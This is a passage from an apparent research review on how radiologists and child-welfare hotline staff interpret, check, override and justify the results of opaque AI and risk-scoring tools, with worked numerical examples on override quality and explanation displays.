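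Sensible teams would therefore defer to the score mainly on difficult cases. Most of the reports in Douglas County were ambiguous, yet teams almost never deferred. They may have had good reason. The tool predicted removals, not whether a report deserved an investigation, and a team could reasonably have thought it much less reliable for deciding whether to investigate.

The staff's selective criticism of the tool is better evidence of bias. A low score can result from a lack of records, even when the new allegation is alarming. Staff knew this and mentioned it when a score was lower than they expected. Nobody mentioned it when a low score matched a decision to screen out, although the same weakness affected those scores.

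## How workers explain a result when the tool gives no reasons

The Douglas County teams had no list of contributing factors, so they guessed why a score was high or low. Radiologists and hotline staff have done the same with other tools that give no reasons. Some also checked the result against other evidence or ran the tool again with different inputs. Little of this shows up in the tool's records, so a researcher usually has to observe it in person.

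### Three radiology departments

Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, compared three departments of a large American teaching hospital, which they call Urbanside. Fieldwork began in January 2019. Over ten months and more than 500 hours, the researchers took notes on over 1,000 diagnoses by 40 radiologists. They also held 33 interviews, 21 of them informal conversations during work or short breaks, and read the tools' regulatory filings and technical papers.

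A teaching hospital suits this kind of study because senior doctors often explain their reasoning aloud to trainees, so researchers can hear it without asking. The team also watched diagnoses made without AI, some during technical failures, and so learned how radiologists normally settle their doubts.

All three tools used neural networks, and in published tests they had performed about as well as radiologists. None gave reasons for its results. Radiologists formed their own opinion before looking at the tool's result, and in each department the result differed from their opinion in most of the cases observed.

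| | Lung cancer | Breast cancer | Bone age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | CT scans in thin slices, often with earlier scans | Mammograms, earlier images and health records | One X-ray of the hand and a book of standard images |
| What the tool adds | A circle around each suspected nodule (a small growth) | A shape that marks a suspected mass or calcification (a fleck of calcium) | An age in years and months |
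| Radiologists' main worry | Missing a nodule | Deciding whether an abnormality is cancer | Few worries before the tool arrived |
| Usual response to disagreement | Examine the marked spot in several ways | Glance at the mark and dismiss it | Look at the same images again and keep the first answer |

### How lung radiologists checked the marks

A CT scan of the lungs can show hundreds of small white circles that are normal tissue or bone. A radiologist checks one by scrolling through the neighbouring slices. A circle that continues through them as a path is probably a blood vessel, while one that ends abruptly may be a nodule. The radiologist can also change the contrast or open an older scan. One doctor relaxed about a 3 mm nodule after finding that it had been the same size five years earlier.

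The lung radiologists applied these ordinary methods to the tool's circles. The tool circled three places that one radiologist had not flagged. He examined each, rejected one and added the other two to his findings. Another looked at two unexpected marks and decided they were normal bone. Lebovitz and colleagues call this work "AI interrogation practices", meaning what experts do to relate a tool's claims to their own.

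The term is slightly misleading, because the radiologists learned whether the spot looked like a nodule, which is what the patient needed them to know, but not why the tool had circled it. The nurses at Duke did something similar when they read a patient's record before phoning the physician about an unexplained sepsis score.

The lung radiologists showed how much they valued the tool when it failed. One radiologist messaged a technician to ask for the missing result, then phoned, and worked on another case while she waited. When she heard that the service was down, she scrolled through the scan several more times and reluctantly wrote her report without the result. Her willingness to wait is better evidence that she valued the tool than praise in an interview would be, because waiting took time.

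Even in this department, radiologists moved on quickly when the tool agreed with them, so this routine would not have caught a nodule that both had missed.

### Why the other two departments checked less

Each breast radiologist read images from more than 100 patients on a typical day, spending an average of less than three minutes per patient. The tool marked many harmless calcifications. After years of seeing these marks, the radiologists usually glanced at them and dismissed them, which one called "blowing it off".

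A quick dismissal isn't necessarily thoughtless, though Lebovitz and colleagues classify it as "unengaged" use. One radiologist ignored a mark that added nothing, because she had already found the mass in images from a couple of years before. Dismissing a mark on tissue she had never examined closely would have been much riskier. To tell these cases apart, an observer has to note which areas the radiologist studied before the marks appeared.

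It's also unclear whether ignoring the tool harmed patients. In one case, a radiologist called a patient back because of an area the tool hadn't marked. A colleague judged from the new images that the area was benign, so trusting the tool might have spared the patient a second visit. But the researchers had no long-term health records to confirm this, and a radiologist who cancelled follow-up whenever the tool found nothing might miss a cancer.

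The bone-age radiologists judge whether a child's skeleton is developing normally by matching an X-ray of the hand to a book of standard images, mostly a year apart in age. When the tool's answer differed from theirs, they had only the same X-ray and book to consult. One radiologist estimated a child's bone age at between 8 and 9, saw that the tool's figure was close to 10, and went back to the book to find out why. She found nothing new and kept her answer.

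She and a colleague once debated whether the tool relied on the wrist bones, which would have given them a reason to disagree with it, but neither knew. Lebovitz and colleagues later learned from published papers that the algorithm could produce a heatmap of the areas that mattered most, but the hospital had not installed that feature.

In an earlier report from the same hospital, *Diagnostic Doubt and Artificial Intelligence*, Lebovitz (2019) found that radiologists changed the tool's answer in over 68% of cases, by one month to two and a half years. The software had entered that answer in the report automatically. The figure probably overstates how often radiologists disagreed with the tool, since some changes may only have been rounding to a whole year. The unchanged answers are also hard to interpret, because leaving a number in place takes no effort. One radiologist who thought a child's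 bone age was 14 was happy to leave "14 years 2 months", since normal variation is far larger than two months.

The tool also changed how some radiologists expressed their own judgements. One dictated a bone age of 13 years and 4 months. When Lebovitz asked how she arrived at this figure, she said she had been reporting months since the AI started doing so. A colleague rejected such precision, saying she could perhaps divide a year into quarters but not twelfths.

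### How often did the tool change a diagnosis?

The two reports give different accounts of the lung department. In 2019, Lebovitz wrote that its radiologists, like the breast radiologists, checked the tool's marks quickly and rarely changed a diagnosis in any meaningful way. In 2022, Lebovitz and colleagues wrote that the lung radiologists regularly changed their initial opinion after checking the marks. The reports also differ on seniority. The earlier one describes some senior doctors as using the marks less consistently than trainees, but Lebovitz and colleagues later found that senior and junior radiologists used the tools in similar ways.

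The 2019 report drew on about half as many diagnoses, so the later observations may have revealed a difference between the departments that was not obvious at first. The researchers may also have reinterpreted what they had already seen. Neither report counts how often a result changed a diagnosis in each department. The individual cases show that careful checking took place, but not how common it was.

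The cause of the difference is uncertain too. Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that radiologists check more when the tool reduces their doubts, when they have time and when they have rich images to examine. All three departments were under time pressure, so time alone can't explain the pattern. The departments also differed in disease, images and tool, and three cases are too few to separate these influences. A comparison within the lung department would help test whether radiologists check more when they have rich evidence. If they do, the same radiologists should investigate the tool's marks more thoroughly for patients with earlier scans than for those without.

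### What the checking cost

The AI tools took extra time in all three departments at Urbanside, even on simple cases, although radiologists had expected them to save time on routine work. Doctors consult a colleague only when they are unusually unsure, but the tools produced a result for every patient, and each disagreement between tool and doctor created a new doubt to settle.

The researchers did not measure this time in minutes. On a list of 100 mammograms, an extra 30 seconds per patient would add 50 minutes to the day. A lung radiologist thought the time was well spent because the tool made nodules stand out, but a breast radiologist called it "just another step for me to do". If managers believe a vendor's promise of faster work and shorten the time allowed for each case, radiologists may have to give up the checking that made the tool useful.

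A hospital could roughly estimate how long radiologists spend settling disagreements with the tool by using its viewing software to record the time between when the tool's result appears and when the radiologist signs the report. It would then compare the times for cases where the two disagreed with those where they agreed. The estimate would be too high if disagreements were more common in difficult cases.

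### Guesses and trial runs at the Pittsburgh hotline

Kawakami and colleagues found that staff at the Allegheny hotline, who had no image to re-examine, had developed other ways to make sense of the family score.

Screeners made a game of looking up a family's records and betting on the score before running the tool. A screener who noticed a long history with the agency might predict a high score, then run the tool to check. Kawakami and colleagues report that these predictions were often accurate, but give no error rates.

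Accurate guesses don't prove that staff understood the model. Families with many earlier reports may also have other characteristics that raise the score, so a screener who looked only at the number of reports could guess the score accurately but be wrong about the reasons for it. One screener concluded that other factors must be involved after seeing families with long histories get modest scores.

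The open-office discussions of surprising scores were unofficial, since the procedure gave each case to one screener and one supervisor. Staff could correct one another's theories in these discussions, or spread a mistaken one. By the time of the study they were having fewer such critical discussions, partly because they no longer expected managers to act on their feedback. A researcher who arrives years after a tool's launch may therefore hear much less of this talk than there was earlier.

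Some staff also produced their own counterfactual explanations by running the tool first without a relative, then with the relative included, and comparing the scores. If the score rose from 12 to 17 when a screener added the father, for example, the screener could reasonably conclude that including him made the difference.

But the comparison can't show what about the father mattered. Adding him brings in his records and also increases the number of parents, which the model counts separately. The tool displays only the highest child's score, so a relative could also affect one child's score without changing the displayed number. The tool was also erratic at times. One supervisor saw a score fall from 14 to 7 on repeated runs, with no apparent change in the inputs. Running the same case several times unchanged before trying this method would show how much the score moves by itself.

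### Checking beliefs against the model

Kawakami and colleagues used the county's published documents to check common staff beliefs against the model's weights. A weight is the amount by which a variable raises or lowers the result when everything else stays the same.

| What staff believed | What the documents show |
|---|---|
| Repeated reports raise the score | Correct |
| Younger alleged victims get higher scores | Largely correct: infants, toddlers and preschool children add more than teenagers |
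| More people on the report means a higher score | Correct for parents, alleged perpetrators and alleged victims, but a larger number of children lowers the score |
| Contact with public services raises the score | Partly correct: records of substance abuse raise it slightly and those of neurotic disorders lower it slightly, but the model stopped using welfare records in November 2018 |
| Criminal history raises the score | Correct for an alleged victim's recent juvenile probation |

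The mistake about children is understandable because staff never see one variable change while the others stay the same. In an invented example, each extra parent adds three points to the model's total and each extra child subtracts one. A family with one more child and one more father would gain two points, and a screener could easily attribute the increase to the child. Each additional child also gives the family another chance of a high score. Staff may therefore have correctly noticed that large families tend to get high scores but mistaken the number of children for the reason.

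These beliefs mattered because staff used them to decide how seriously to take a score. Repeated reports do raise the score, so it was sensible to doubt a high score when the reports came from parents in a custody dispute. But a screener who discounted a score because the family had many children would be adjusting it in the wrong direction, since the number of children had already lowered it. A supervisor who described public assistance as one of the things driving the score was objecting to information the model no longer used.

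Kawakami and colleagues could check whether staff were right about the direction of an effect, but not about its size. A researcher could test both with pairs of invented families that differ in only one respect. Staff would predict which family the model would score higher and by how much, and the researcher would then run both families through the model. Someone guessing at random would pick the right family in about half of the pairs.

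### Recording explanations away from the screen

| Where to look | What to write down | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Talk | Any guess made before the result appears, each reason offered afterwards, and whether anyone checks it | People may explain more than usual because a researcher is listening |
| Comparison with other evidence | The first judgement, the tool's result, the images or records the worker reopens, and the final judgement | A quick dismissal may rest on a careful look earlier |
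| Trial runs | The inputs and result of every run, in order, and which result the worker keeps | The result may change by itself, or the worker may be looking for a preferred answer |

The researcher also needs technical documents that match the version in use.

### Should the tool supply the reasons?

The Pittsburgh findings suggest that the tool should give reasons. Staff explained scores to themselves anyway, and some of their explanations were wrong. Several thought they would use the score better if they understood it. One asked for the three factors that mattered most in each case, and another wanted to remove items and see the new score. A display can help without revealing any weights. The tool in *Better Together?* lists a separate score for each child, so a worker can at least see which child accounts for the family's score.

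Many researchers favour explainable AI as a remedy for models that users can't inspect. Zając, Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Clinically Useful AI*, describe it as the most promising response. They also report that radiologists still make little use of AI, often because the available tools don't fit the problems they face at work, a mismatch that explanations would not fix.

In *Critical Engagement*, Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025) make a philosophical case for transparency in medicine. They call a model transparent if a practitioner can realistically learn the relevant facts about how it reached its result. This allows "critical engagement", in which a doctor examines the reasons for the model's result much as she would a colleague's reasons before deciding whether to change her mind.

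In their main example, a doctor prefers one treatment, but a model recommends another, partly because of the patient's ethnicity. She looks into this and learns of a genetic risk she had overlooked, so she changes her decision. She could have reached the same decision by deferring to an opaque model, but she would have learned nothing to use with her next patient.

Lim and colleagues argue that a doctor faces a dilemma when the model gives no reasons. If the model is more accurate than she is, keeping to her own view will probably lead to worse decisions. If she defers, she has to abandon her judgement without knowing what is wrong with it, which they regard as a threat to her integrity. She might also invent an explanation for the model's advice and deceive both herself and the patient.

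The lung radiologists at Urbanside often settled the disagreement by examining the evidence again, without knowing why the model gave its result. This argument leaves out that option. The dilemma is most serious when there is no more evidence to examine, as with a single X-ray of a hand, or no time to look again.

Lim and colleagues accept that an opaque model may be preferable if it is more accurate, and that emergency staff may have no time for critical engagement. They also require an explanation to reflect closely how the model reached its result, so LIME's simplified imitation of a model would qualify only when it is close to the original.

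This requirement matters because a language model can write a persuasive justification for a result that another model reached by a different process. Lim and colleagues compare this to a doctor who hires a skilled speaker to defend all her decisions. Better language models could make the problem worse, because their mistakes would be harder to spot. Hotline staff who replaced their own invented reasons with a computer's invented reasons would be no better informed and might be more confident.

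Even an accurate explanation can be puzzling. Lim and colleagues discuss a hypothetical model that recommends palliative care instead of chemotherapy partly because the patient plays badminton. They suggest that the doctor could treat badminton as a sign of an active life and discuss the patient's priorities. That conversation might be useful, but the doctor would still be guessing why badminton affected the recommendation, much as the hotline staff guessed at the reasons for their scores.

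### Could a reason discourage checking?

The lung radiologists had to investigate the circles because the tool gave them no reasons. An explanation might not have made them less careful. Some evidence suggests that displays can distract people from the underlying material. One lung radiologist told Lebovitz that she turned on the tool's marks only at the end, because otherwise her eyes went straight to them. In Rollwagen's scheduling experiment, reasons drew attention away from the roster. Neither result shows that people made worse decisions. Lim and colleagues cite two 2023 studies, by Vasconcelos and colleagues and by Vered and colleagues, in which explanations reduced excessive reliance on automated systems, although the effect depended on the kind of explanation and the task.

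The other two departments are also evidence against this conclusion, because their tools gave no reasons either and the radiologists mostly did not investigate. Withholding reasons is therefore not enough to make people check. No department at Urbanside used a tool that gave explanations, so the study can't show what effect explanations would have had. Lebovitz and colleagues expect explanations to make checking easier, but not necessarily to make busy professionals willing to do it. They still recommend more transparent tools.

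Giving a reason is most justified when it directs workers to something they can check and would otherwise miss. If a display listed the father's record as the main factor, a screener could ask whether he had any contact with the child. A heatmap centred on the wrist would have shown the bone-age radiologists which bones to discuss.

Giving a reason is riskier when workers might rely on it instead of looking at evidence they already have. Suppose the lung tool described a spot as "solid, 6 mm, unchanged since 2018". A busy radiologist might accept this and not open the 2018 scan. The hospital could test for this on old cases by showing some radiologists only the circle and others the circle with a description that is occasionally wrong. It would mainly measure how often each group opened the earlier scan and how many wrong descriptions the second group noticed.

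## Tracing overrides to what workers knew and what the organisation allowed

Workers' theories about a score matter most when they decide whether to override it. An agency's database records an override only as a mismatch between the tool's recommendation and the worker's decision. The worker may have had information missing from the model's data, misunderstood the score, or accepted it and still thought an investigation would do no good. A researcher has to reconstruct the case to find out which of these happened.

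### Reconstructing an override

| What to establish | Where to look | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| What the tool had | The inputs and the screen, as they were at that moment | A score recalculated later from corrected records |
| What the worker had | Call notes, the files the worker opened, memories of earlier calls | A fact may be in a database without the worker having read it |
| What people said | Conversations between the screener, the supervisor and anyone nearby | The written reason may be the most acceptable one, not the main one |
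| What disagreement cost | Forms, approvals, review meetings, the workload of whoever gets the case next | Agreeing can have costs too |

The researcher should also reconstruct some cases with similar scores in which the worker followed the tool. If a screener says they closed a case scored 19 because the parents were feuding, but that week sent on three other cases with the same score and feuding parents, the feud was not the whole reason.

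Overrides are hard to count. By one count, staff closed 39% of the reports that the first version of the Allegheny tool flagged for mandatory investigation, but *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* gives 34%. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) gives 21%, but it counts children instead of reports and uses scores that the county recalculated afterwards. Because of a software fault, many reports that should have displayed the mandatory flag did not, so the 21% includes some "overrides" where staff had never seen the recommendation.

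### What staff knew that the model did not

Kawakami and colleagues found that screeners used their phone calls to work out the circumstances behind a family's records, and passed these explanations on to supervisors. One screener described a high score that seemed to come mainly from the records of a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. Staff found no other sign of immediate danger and overrode the score.

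During the researchers' visits, a few screeners handled reports whose high scores they attributed to people repeatedly reporting the same family. Cheng and colleagues describe one case in which a divorced couple had reported each other three times and the county had substantiated none of the allegations. The model has no information about why people make reports.

Staff also overrode low scores. In one case, a caller raised worrying details about a relative who was visiting a child. The model had no record of the visit, so the relative could not affect the score, and staff sent the report for investigation. Researchers watched another screener handle a report that a mother was withholding her daughter's prescribed psychiatric medicine. The software's default was to close the report, but the screener planned to override it because the allegation was serious and the family had one similar earlier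 report.

An explanation display could have pointed the screener to the father's record, but it could not have listed the visiting relative as a contributing factor. A list of the people the model had counted might still have prompted a screener to notice who was missing.

Workers sometimes override a score for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Cheng and colleagues watched a screener handle a report about a child who was already in custody. A judge had told the county to look into the family, which had used public behavioural health services more than 50 times. The screener predicted a high score and got a 20, which may have been accurate, but still wanted to close the report because investigating the family of a child in custody seemed pointless.

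In other cases the reason is hard to record on a form. A single mother of four had a score of 11, which the screener considered low. The report mentioned drug use and the children's bad teeth, and the family had a recent truancy report. The screener recommended an investigation because of the combination, and said one or two of these concerns alone would not have been enough. If the agency asked staff to choose one reason from a menu, the record would not show that the decision depended on the combination.

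The researchers did not follow the children afterwards, so it isn't clear that the workers were right in any of these cases. The father's absence is good evidence about the child's safety that week, but the tool predicts removal over two years, and he might have come home in that time. Parents who report each other out of spite may sometimes be telling the truth. The cases show that staff had relevant information the model lacked, but not how often it led them to a better decision.

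### A glitch that displayed the wrong scores

A fault in the tool let researchers study this on a larger scale. For more than a year after the launch in August 2016, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the model calculated scores as if parts of a family's history did not exist. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova compared the scores staff saw with the scores they should have seen. The 2022 version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* covers 10,946 reports from this period. The displayed score was correct for only 22% of them, too low for 53% and too high for 24%. Most errors were small, and only about 10% of cases were off by more than five points.

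Staff treated reports with the same displayed score differently, so they were not following the screen blindly. The 2020 version reports that, when the displayed score was between 11 and 15, staff screened in almost 60% of the reports whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. Caseworkers who then visited the families opened a case for more than half of the first group but only 15% of the second. Staff also seemed to catch some errors in the other direction, screening in 66% of all reports with a mandatory flag but 57% of those flagged by mistake.

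This is strong evidence against blind adherence, but it does not show that staff noticed the errors. A screener who never looked at the score would have produced much the same pattern, because families whose scores were too low had worse histories than their displayed scores indicated, and those histories were still in the records that screeners read. Staff did pay some attention to the tool, though. After the launch, they investigated 71% of the highest-risk reports, up from 58%, while the share of all reports they investigated stayed at around 45%.

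The 2022 version adds two qualifications. The glitch was not random, since the researchers could partly predict the size of the error from other facts about the case. Reports with scores that were too low may therefore have been more serious in ways that even the correct score missed. The odds that staff would investigate these reports were also 70% higher than for reports with the same correct score and no error.

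The evidence about false alarms is also thin. Only 41 reports in the 2022 data displayed a mandatory flag by mistake. If the 57% comes from a similar number of cases, its margin of error is roughly 15 percentage points either way, and the difference from 66% could easily be due to chance. The later analysis hints at the opposite problem, because staff seemed more likely to investigate when a flag appeared by mistake than in similar cases without one, and those investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. Neither result met the researchers' standard for statistical significance.

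The flag may have made little difference to whether staff investigated the reports that warranted it. Of the 2,849 reports that should have displayed the flag, 1,958 did not, yet staff investigated them at about the same rate as those that did. This may be because many of them still showed fairly high scores on the screen.

De-Arteaga and colleagues raise the question of whether displaying the tool's inputs would have helped screeners, but they don't have the data to answer it. A screener who had just read a file with five reports in it might have spotted the fault from a line such as "Earlier reports: 0". But a screener who had not yet opened the file might have taken the zero as a reason not to open it. Displaying the inputs would therefore be safer after the worker has searched the records than before.

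The researchers also point out that many of the screeners had learned to read the records before the tool existed. This was less true when Kawakami and colleagues visited in 2021. Four of the nine screeners they interviewed had never done the job without the tool. The glitch study can't show whether staff like these would be as good at compensating for a wrong score.

### Overrides and racial disparity

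Cheng and colleagues simulated what would have happened if the county had let the tool decide alone. They took reports from August 2016 to May 2018 in which staff had a choice, and applied a policy of investigating every child with a score of 15 or more and no others. The policy would have screened in 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. Staff using the tool actually screened in 61.8% of Black children and 52.8% of white children, a gap of nine points.

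Staff disagreed with the simulated policy about equally often for Black children (about 35%) and white children (about 37%), but in different directions. They closed reports that the policy would have investigated for 22.3% of all Black children and 17.6% of white children. They investigated reports that it would have closed for 13.1% of Black children and about 19.5% of white children. (The paper prints 29.5% for the last figure, but its own totals imply 19.5%.) Comparing only override rates by race would therefore miss how the gap narrowed.

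In April 2022 the county told the researchers that they had used the wrong dataset and the wrong rules for excluding cases. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeated the work with new data, which cut the number of records from 51,750 to 35,697. The main result held, but the researchers withdrew their claim that the tool alone was more accurate than staff. In the first analysis, the tool was right for 51% of children and staff for 46.5%, as measured by later removals and new reports. In the second, the tool was right for 48.4% and staff for 50.4%.

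The new data also made the two policies less comparable, because they now differed in how many children were investigated as well as which ones. Staff investigated about 47% of Black and white children, while the simulated policy would have investigated about 59%. The 2022 version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* avoids this problem by simulating the same number of investigations as staff carried out, and it still finds a larger gap for the tool alone than for staff. The table gives the gap in percentage points between Black children and the comparison group in each analysis. The last row counts reports instead of children and compares reports involving a Black child with all others.

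| Analysis | Staff before the tool | Simulated tool alone | Staff with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | 11.3 | 20 | 9 |
| Stapleton and colleagues | 7.8 | 17.9 | 7.1 |
| *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, 2022 version | 9 | 15 | 9 |

*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) dismisses the comparison with the tool alone as "purely theoretical", because the county never intended to remove the staff. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped to develop the tool. The paper compares decisions before and after the launch, using data from 2010 to 2020, and estimates that the tool reduced the racial gap in screening by 3.3 points. Most of the change was in high-risk reports. In another county, where few children were Black, *Better Together?* found that access to a score narrowed the gap among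 low-risk children instead.

Both findings can be true, because scores can be more unequal than staff decisions and still narrow the gap when staff use them selectively. For example, the scores can draw attention to high-risk white families whom staff had tended to overlook. The 2020 version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* found slight evidence of this, with investigations of the highest-risk reports rising after the launch for both groups, but a little more for white children. A county needs the before-and-after comparison to decide whether to introduce a tool, but the simulations are a better guide to whether to restrict overrides, because they estimate what would happen without them.

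It is harder to say why staff disagreed in this pattern. Some screeners told Cheng and colleagues that Black families attract more unfounded reports and that they tried to allow for this. Others said they paid no attention to race, and one supervisor called the smaller gap "not the intention, just the outcome". But the researchers interviewed staff in 2021 about decisions from 2016 to 2018, and showed them the disparity figures before asking for their thoughts. Staff may have come up with reasons for the flattering result only after seeing it.

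A smaller gap is also not necessarily fairer. If staff closed reports about Black children who were in danger, the gap would shrink but those children would be worse off. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that some of the disparity may reflect real differences in need or risk.

### What it cost to disagree

Overriding a mandatory flag took more work than accepting it because staff had to type out a reason. The tool's designers hoped this would make people stop and think. Staff could also use the text box to report scores that looked wrong. Kawakami and colleagues found that staff considered the task tedious and did not know whether anyone used what they wrote. The replies they did get tended to explain why the score was right. Some staff found these replies dismissive or even hostile and stopped sending feedback.

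An analytics team held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode mandatory reports. No interviewee knew of an official limit, but staff felt they had exceeded an unspoken one in some months. One supervisor described screeners asking whether they really had to send on a report with a high score but a minor allegation. The supervisor would talk it through with them, partly because "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool". Some screeners and supervisors admitted that they sometimes agreed with the score against their best judgement.

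Staff were also under pressure to screen reports out, because every report they screened in became work for an investigator. Investigators had complained to one supervisor about some of these reports, and the researchers watched this supervisor close a report with a score of 13 to spare the investigators. One screener guessed that following the tool every time would require at least 50% more investigators. In Stapleton and colleagues' simulation the increase would have been about 27%, but the simulation used an older version of the tool and a cut-off that the researchers chose.

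In late 2017, screeners had begun sorting reports before running the tool, so the county had good reason to monitor how they used it. But an override count doesn't distinguish a careless override from one based on a phone call to the jail, and staff who know about the count have a reason to keep it low. Managers would learn more by reading a random sample of cases, including some in which staff agreed with the score, and telling staff what changed as a result.

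Staff told Kawakami and colleagues that they disagreed with the tool less than they used to, partly out of habit and partly because they had given up objecting. To a manager tracking disagreements, this would look like growing confidence in the tool.

Overrides that workers decide against are especially hard to study, because workers give a reason on the form only when they disagree with the tool. Allegheny's procedure does record the screener's own risk rating before the tool runs, so a researcher can look for reports that the screener rated low risk and the county then investigated, such as the Pittsburgh call of November 2016. In that case, the score of 19 may have persuaded the screener and his supervisor, or merely made it awkward to close the report. To find out which, a researcher would have to ask them within a day or two, while they still remembered.

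### Why adherence does not measure trust

Many laboratory studies treat adherence as a measure of trust. De-Arteaga and colleagues object that the two differ whenever a tool predicts only part of what matters to the decision. The screener could have trusted the score of 20 completely and still wanted to close the report about the child in custody. The supervisor who sent on reports to avoid criticism may not have trusted the scores at all.

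Adherence means even less when workers can change the score. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarised a two-year study of a child-welfare agency where the law required caseworkers to use several algorithms. One, CANS, rated children's mental-health needs and helped set foster parents' pay. Good foster homes were scarce, so caseworkers often manipulated the ratings to get foster parents more money. A dataset could show caseworkers following the tool's result every time, although they had decided on that result first.

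Interviewers can separate trust from adherence by asking about a specific recent case. They can ask whether the score changed the worker's view of the child's risk, and whether the worker would have made the same decision if nobody reviewed overrides. A worker who answers no to both followed the score without believing it.

### When workers spot errors and still do worse

An override rate is a poor measure of the quality of the overrides, even if nobody is under pressure. In an invented example, a tool makes 300 right recommendations and 100 wrong ones. Workers follow 80% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones.

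| | Followed | Overridden | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Wrong recommendations | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 300 | 100 | 400 |

The workers can tell good advice from bad to some extent, since they are twice as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one. Yet 60 of their 100 overrides reject correct advice, because most of the tool's advice is correct. If every override of a wrong recommendation leads to the right decision, they make 280 right decisions, 240 by accepting correct advice and 40 by overriding wrong advice. They would make 300 by following the tool every time.

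In general, let *p* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *w* the share of wrong recommendations that workers override, and *r* the share of right ones that they override. Overrides increase the number of right decisions only if

*p* × *w* > (1 − *p*) × *r*.

Here *p* is 25%, so to do better than the tool, workers would have to override wrong advice at more than three times the rate at which they override right advice. If the tool were wrong 40% of the time, the same workers would do better than the tool, because they would correct 64 errors and introduce 48.

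The mandatory flags in Allegheny County are an extreme case. In the 2022 data, 891 of the flags displayed were correct and 41 were mistakes. For most of their overrides to remove mistakes, staff would have had to be about 22 times as likely to override a mistaken flag as a correct one, which no plausible amount of skill would achieve. But a "correct" flag means only that the software calculated the score properly. Staff may still have been right to close many of those reports, for the kinds of reasons that screeners gave.

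The calculation also weights all errors equally. If the 40 errors that workers caught would have left children in danger, and the 60 they introduced led only to unnecessary visits, the overrides could do much more good than harm.

The same arithmetic applies to explanation displays. Suppose the agency in the invented example tries two. The first helps workers recognise correct advice, so they reject only 30 of the 300 right recommendations and still catch 40 errors. The second only persuades workers to accept advice, whether right or wrong, and halves both kinds of override.

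| | Right advice overridden | Wrong advice overridden | Adherence | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No display | 60 | 40 | 75% | 280 |
| Informative display | 30 | 40 | 82.5% | 310 |
| Persuasive display | 30 | 20 | 87.5% | 290 |
| Tool followed every time | 0 | 0 | 100% | 300 |

An agency that judged the displays by adherence would choose the persuasive one and make 20 more mistakes than with the informative one.

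## Scores and explanations used to justify decisions to others

Workers have to explain their decisions to other people, so they may want a persuasive display even if it does little to improve those decisions. The Pittsburgh supervisor who faced complaints from investigators told Kawakami and colleagues that it was hard to justify sending them a report on the basis of a score they couldn't see. The same supervisor and three screeners wanted the tool to help them justify decisions to the people affected.

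These four users wanted something they could tell other people, whereas designers of explanations usually imagine a user who is deciding whether to believe an output. An explanation that helps a user defend a decision may have played no part in making it.

### Deciding and defending

A worker can use an explanation to make a decision, in which case it could change what the worker does, or to defend a decision by offering it to someone else as a reason. The same explanation can honestly serve both purposes. For example, a screener might reopen a file because the display lists the father's record, find something worrying there, and tell the supervisor. The doubtful case is when a worker has already decided and then searches the display for support, and the supervisor would hear much the same reason either way.

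The order of events is the best evidence of whether a worker used an explanation to reach a decision or only to justify it. If a worker enters a decision at 10:05 and first opens the explanation at 10:20, while writing the case note, the explanation can't have produced that decision. An explanation opened before the decision was entered may still not have shaped it, since people often make up their minds before they enter a decision. Researchers therefore need to know the worker's provisional view before the output appears. Douglas County's teams routinely stated theirs at that point.

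Workers who open an explanation after reaching a provisional decision may also be checking that decision. If so, they will sometimes find evidence against it and change their minds, or at least mention the evidence in the note. If a worker opens the explanation after each of 100 decisions and never does either, they are probably using it to justify their decisions to whoever reads the note.

Written reasons can give a false impression of how much a score mattered. In this invented example, a judge makes 200 decisions:

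| | Score agreed with the decision | Score disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 140 | 60 |
| Decisions in which the judge cited the score | 84 | 6 |

The judge cites the score in 60% of the cases where it supports the decision and 10% of those where it doesn't. Someone who read only the 90 decisions that cite the score would find that the judge agreed with it 93% of the time, but the judge agreed with it in only 70% of all cases. Researchers therefore also need the decisions in which the judge didn't mention the score. Selective citation doesn't prove that the score had no influence, because judges may not bother to write about considerations they rejected.

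### Following an output from one person to the next

A researcher can start with a copy of the screen and then record how people later restate what it displayed. In another invented example, a tool displays "15 out of 20; 12% of such children enter care within two years". The case note describes the family as "high risk", a colleague hears that "the system flagged them", and the mother hears that there are "serious concerns". None of these statements is a lie, but each gives its audience less to check than the one before.

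| Stage | What to collect | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Case note | Every saved draft, with times | The reasons before and after the worker opened the output |
| Handover | A recording or notes of the conversation | What the sender said and what the recipient could see |
| Supervision | The supervisor's questions and the worker's answers | Cases where the score supported the worker and cases where it didn't |
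| Court hearing | The judge's papers and the transcript | When the judge saw the score and whether anyone mentioned it |
| Conversation with the person affected | The letter or script, and notes of the meeting | The reason given and the reason in the system's records |

Case notes need careful reading because staff write them for colleagues. Procter, Tolmie and Rouncefield (2022), in *Holding AI to Account*, recall Harold Garfinkel and Egon Bittner's study of a Californian psychiatric clinic in the 1950s. Most of the clinic's files lacked information that the researchers expected to find, but they were adequate for staff who knew the patients, each other and the clinic's procedures. Similarly, a note that omits a score doesn't show that nobody used it, since the writer may have assumed that every reader had seen it.

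Notes and ratings can also differ because caseworkers use them to answer different questions. In the Washington State records analysed in *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker*, the checklist recorded at least a moderate risk from a child's inability to protect itself in 45% of the cases where the notes indicated no such risk. A caseworker might rate a child as high-risk on the form because of past sexual abuse, but write in the notes that a parent's protective action has removed the danger. A researcher with only one of the two documents would misunderstand what the caseworker thought.

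### Risk scores in court

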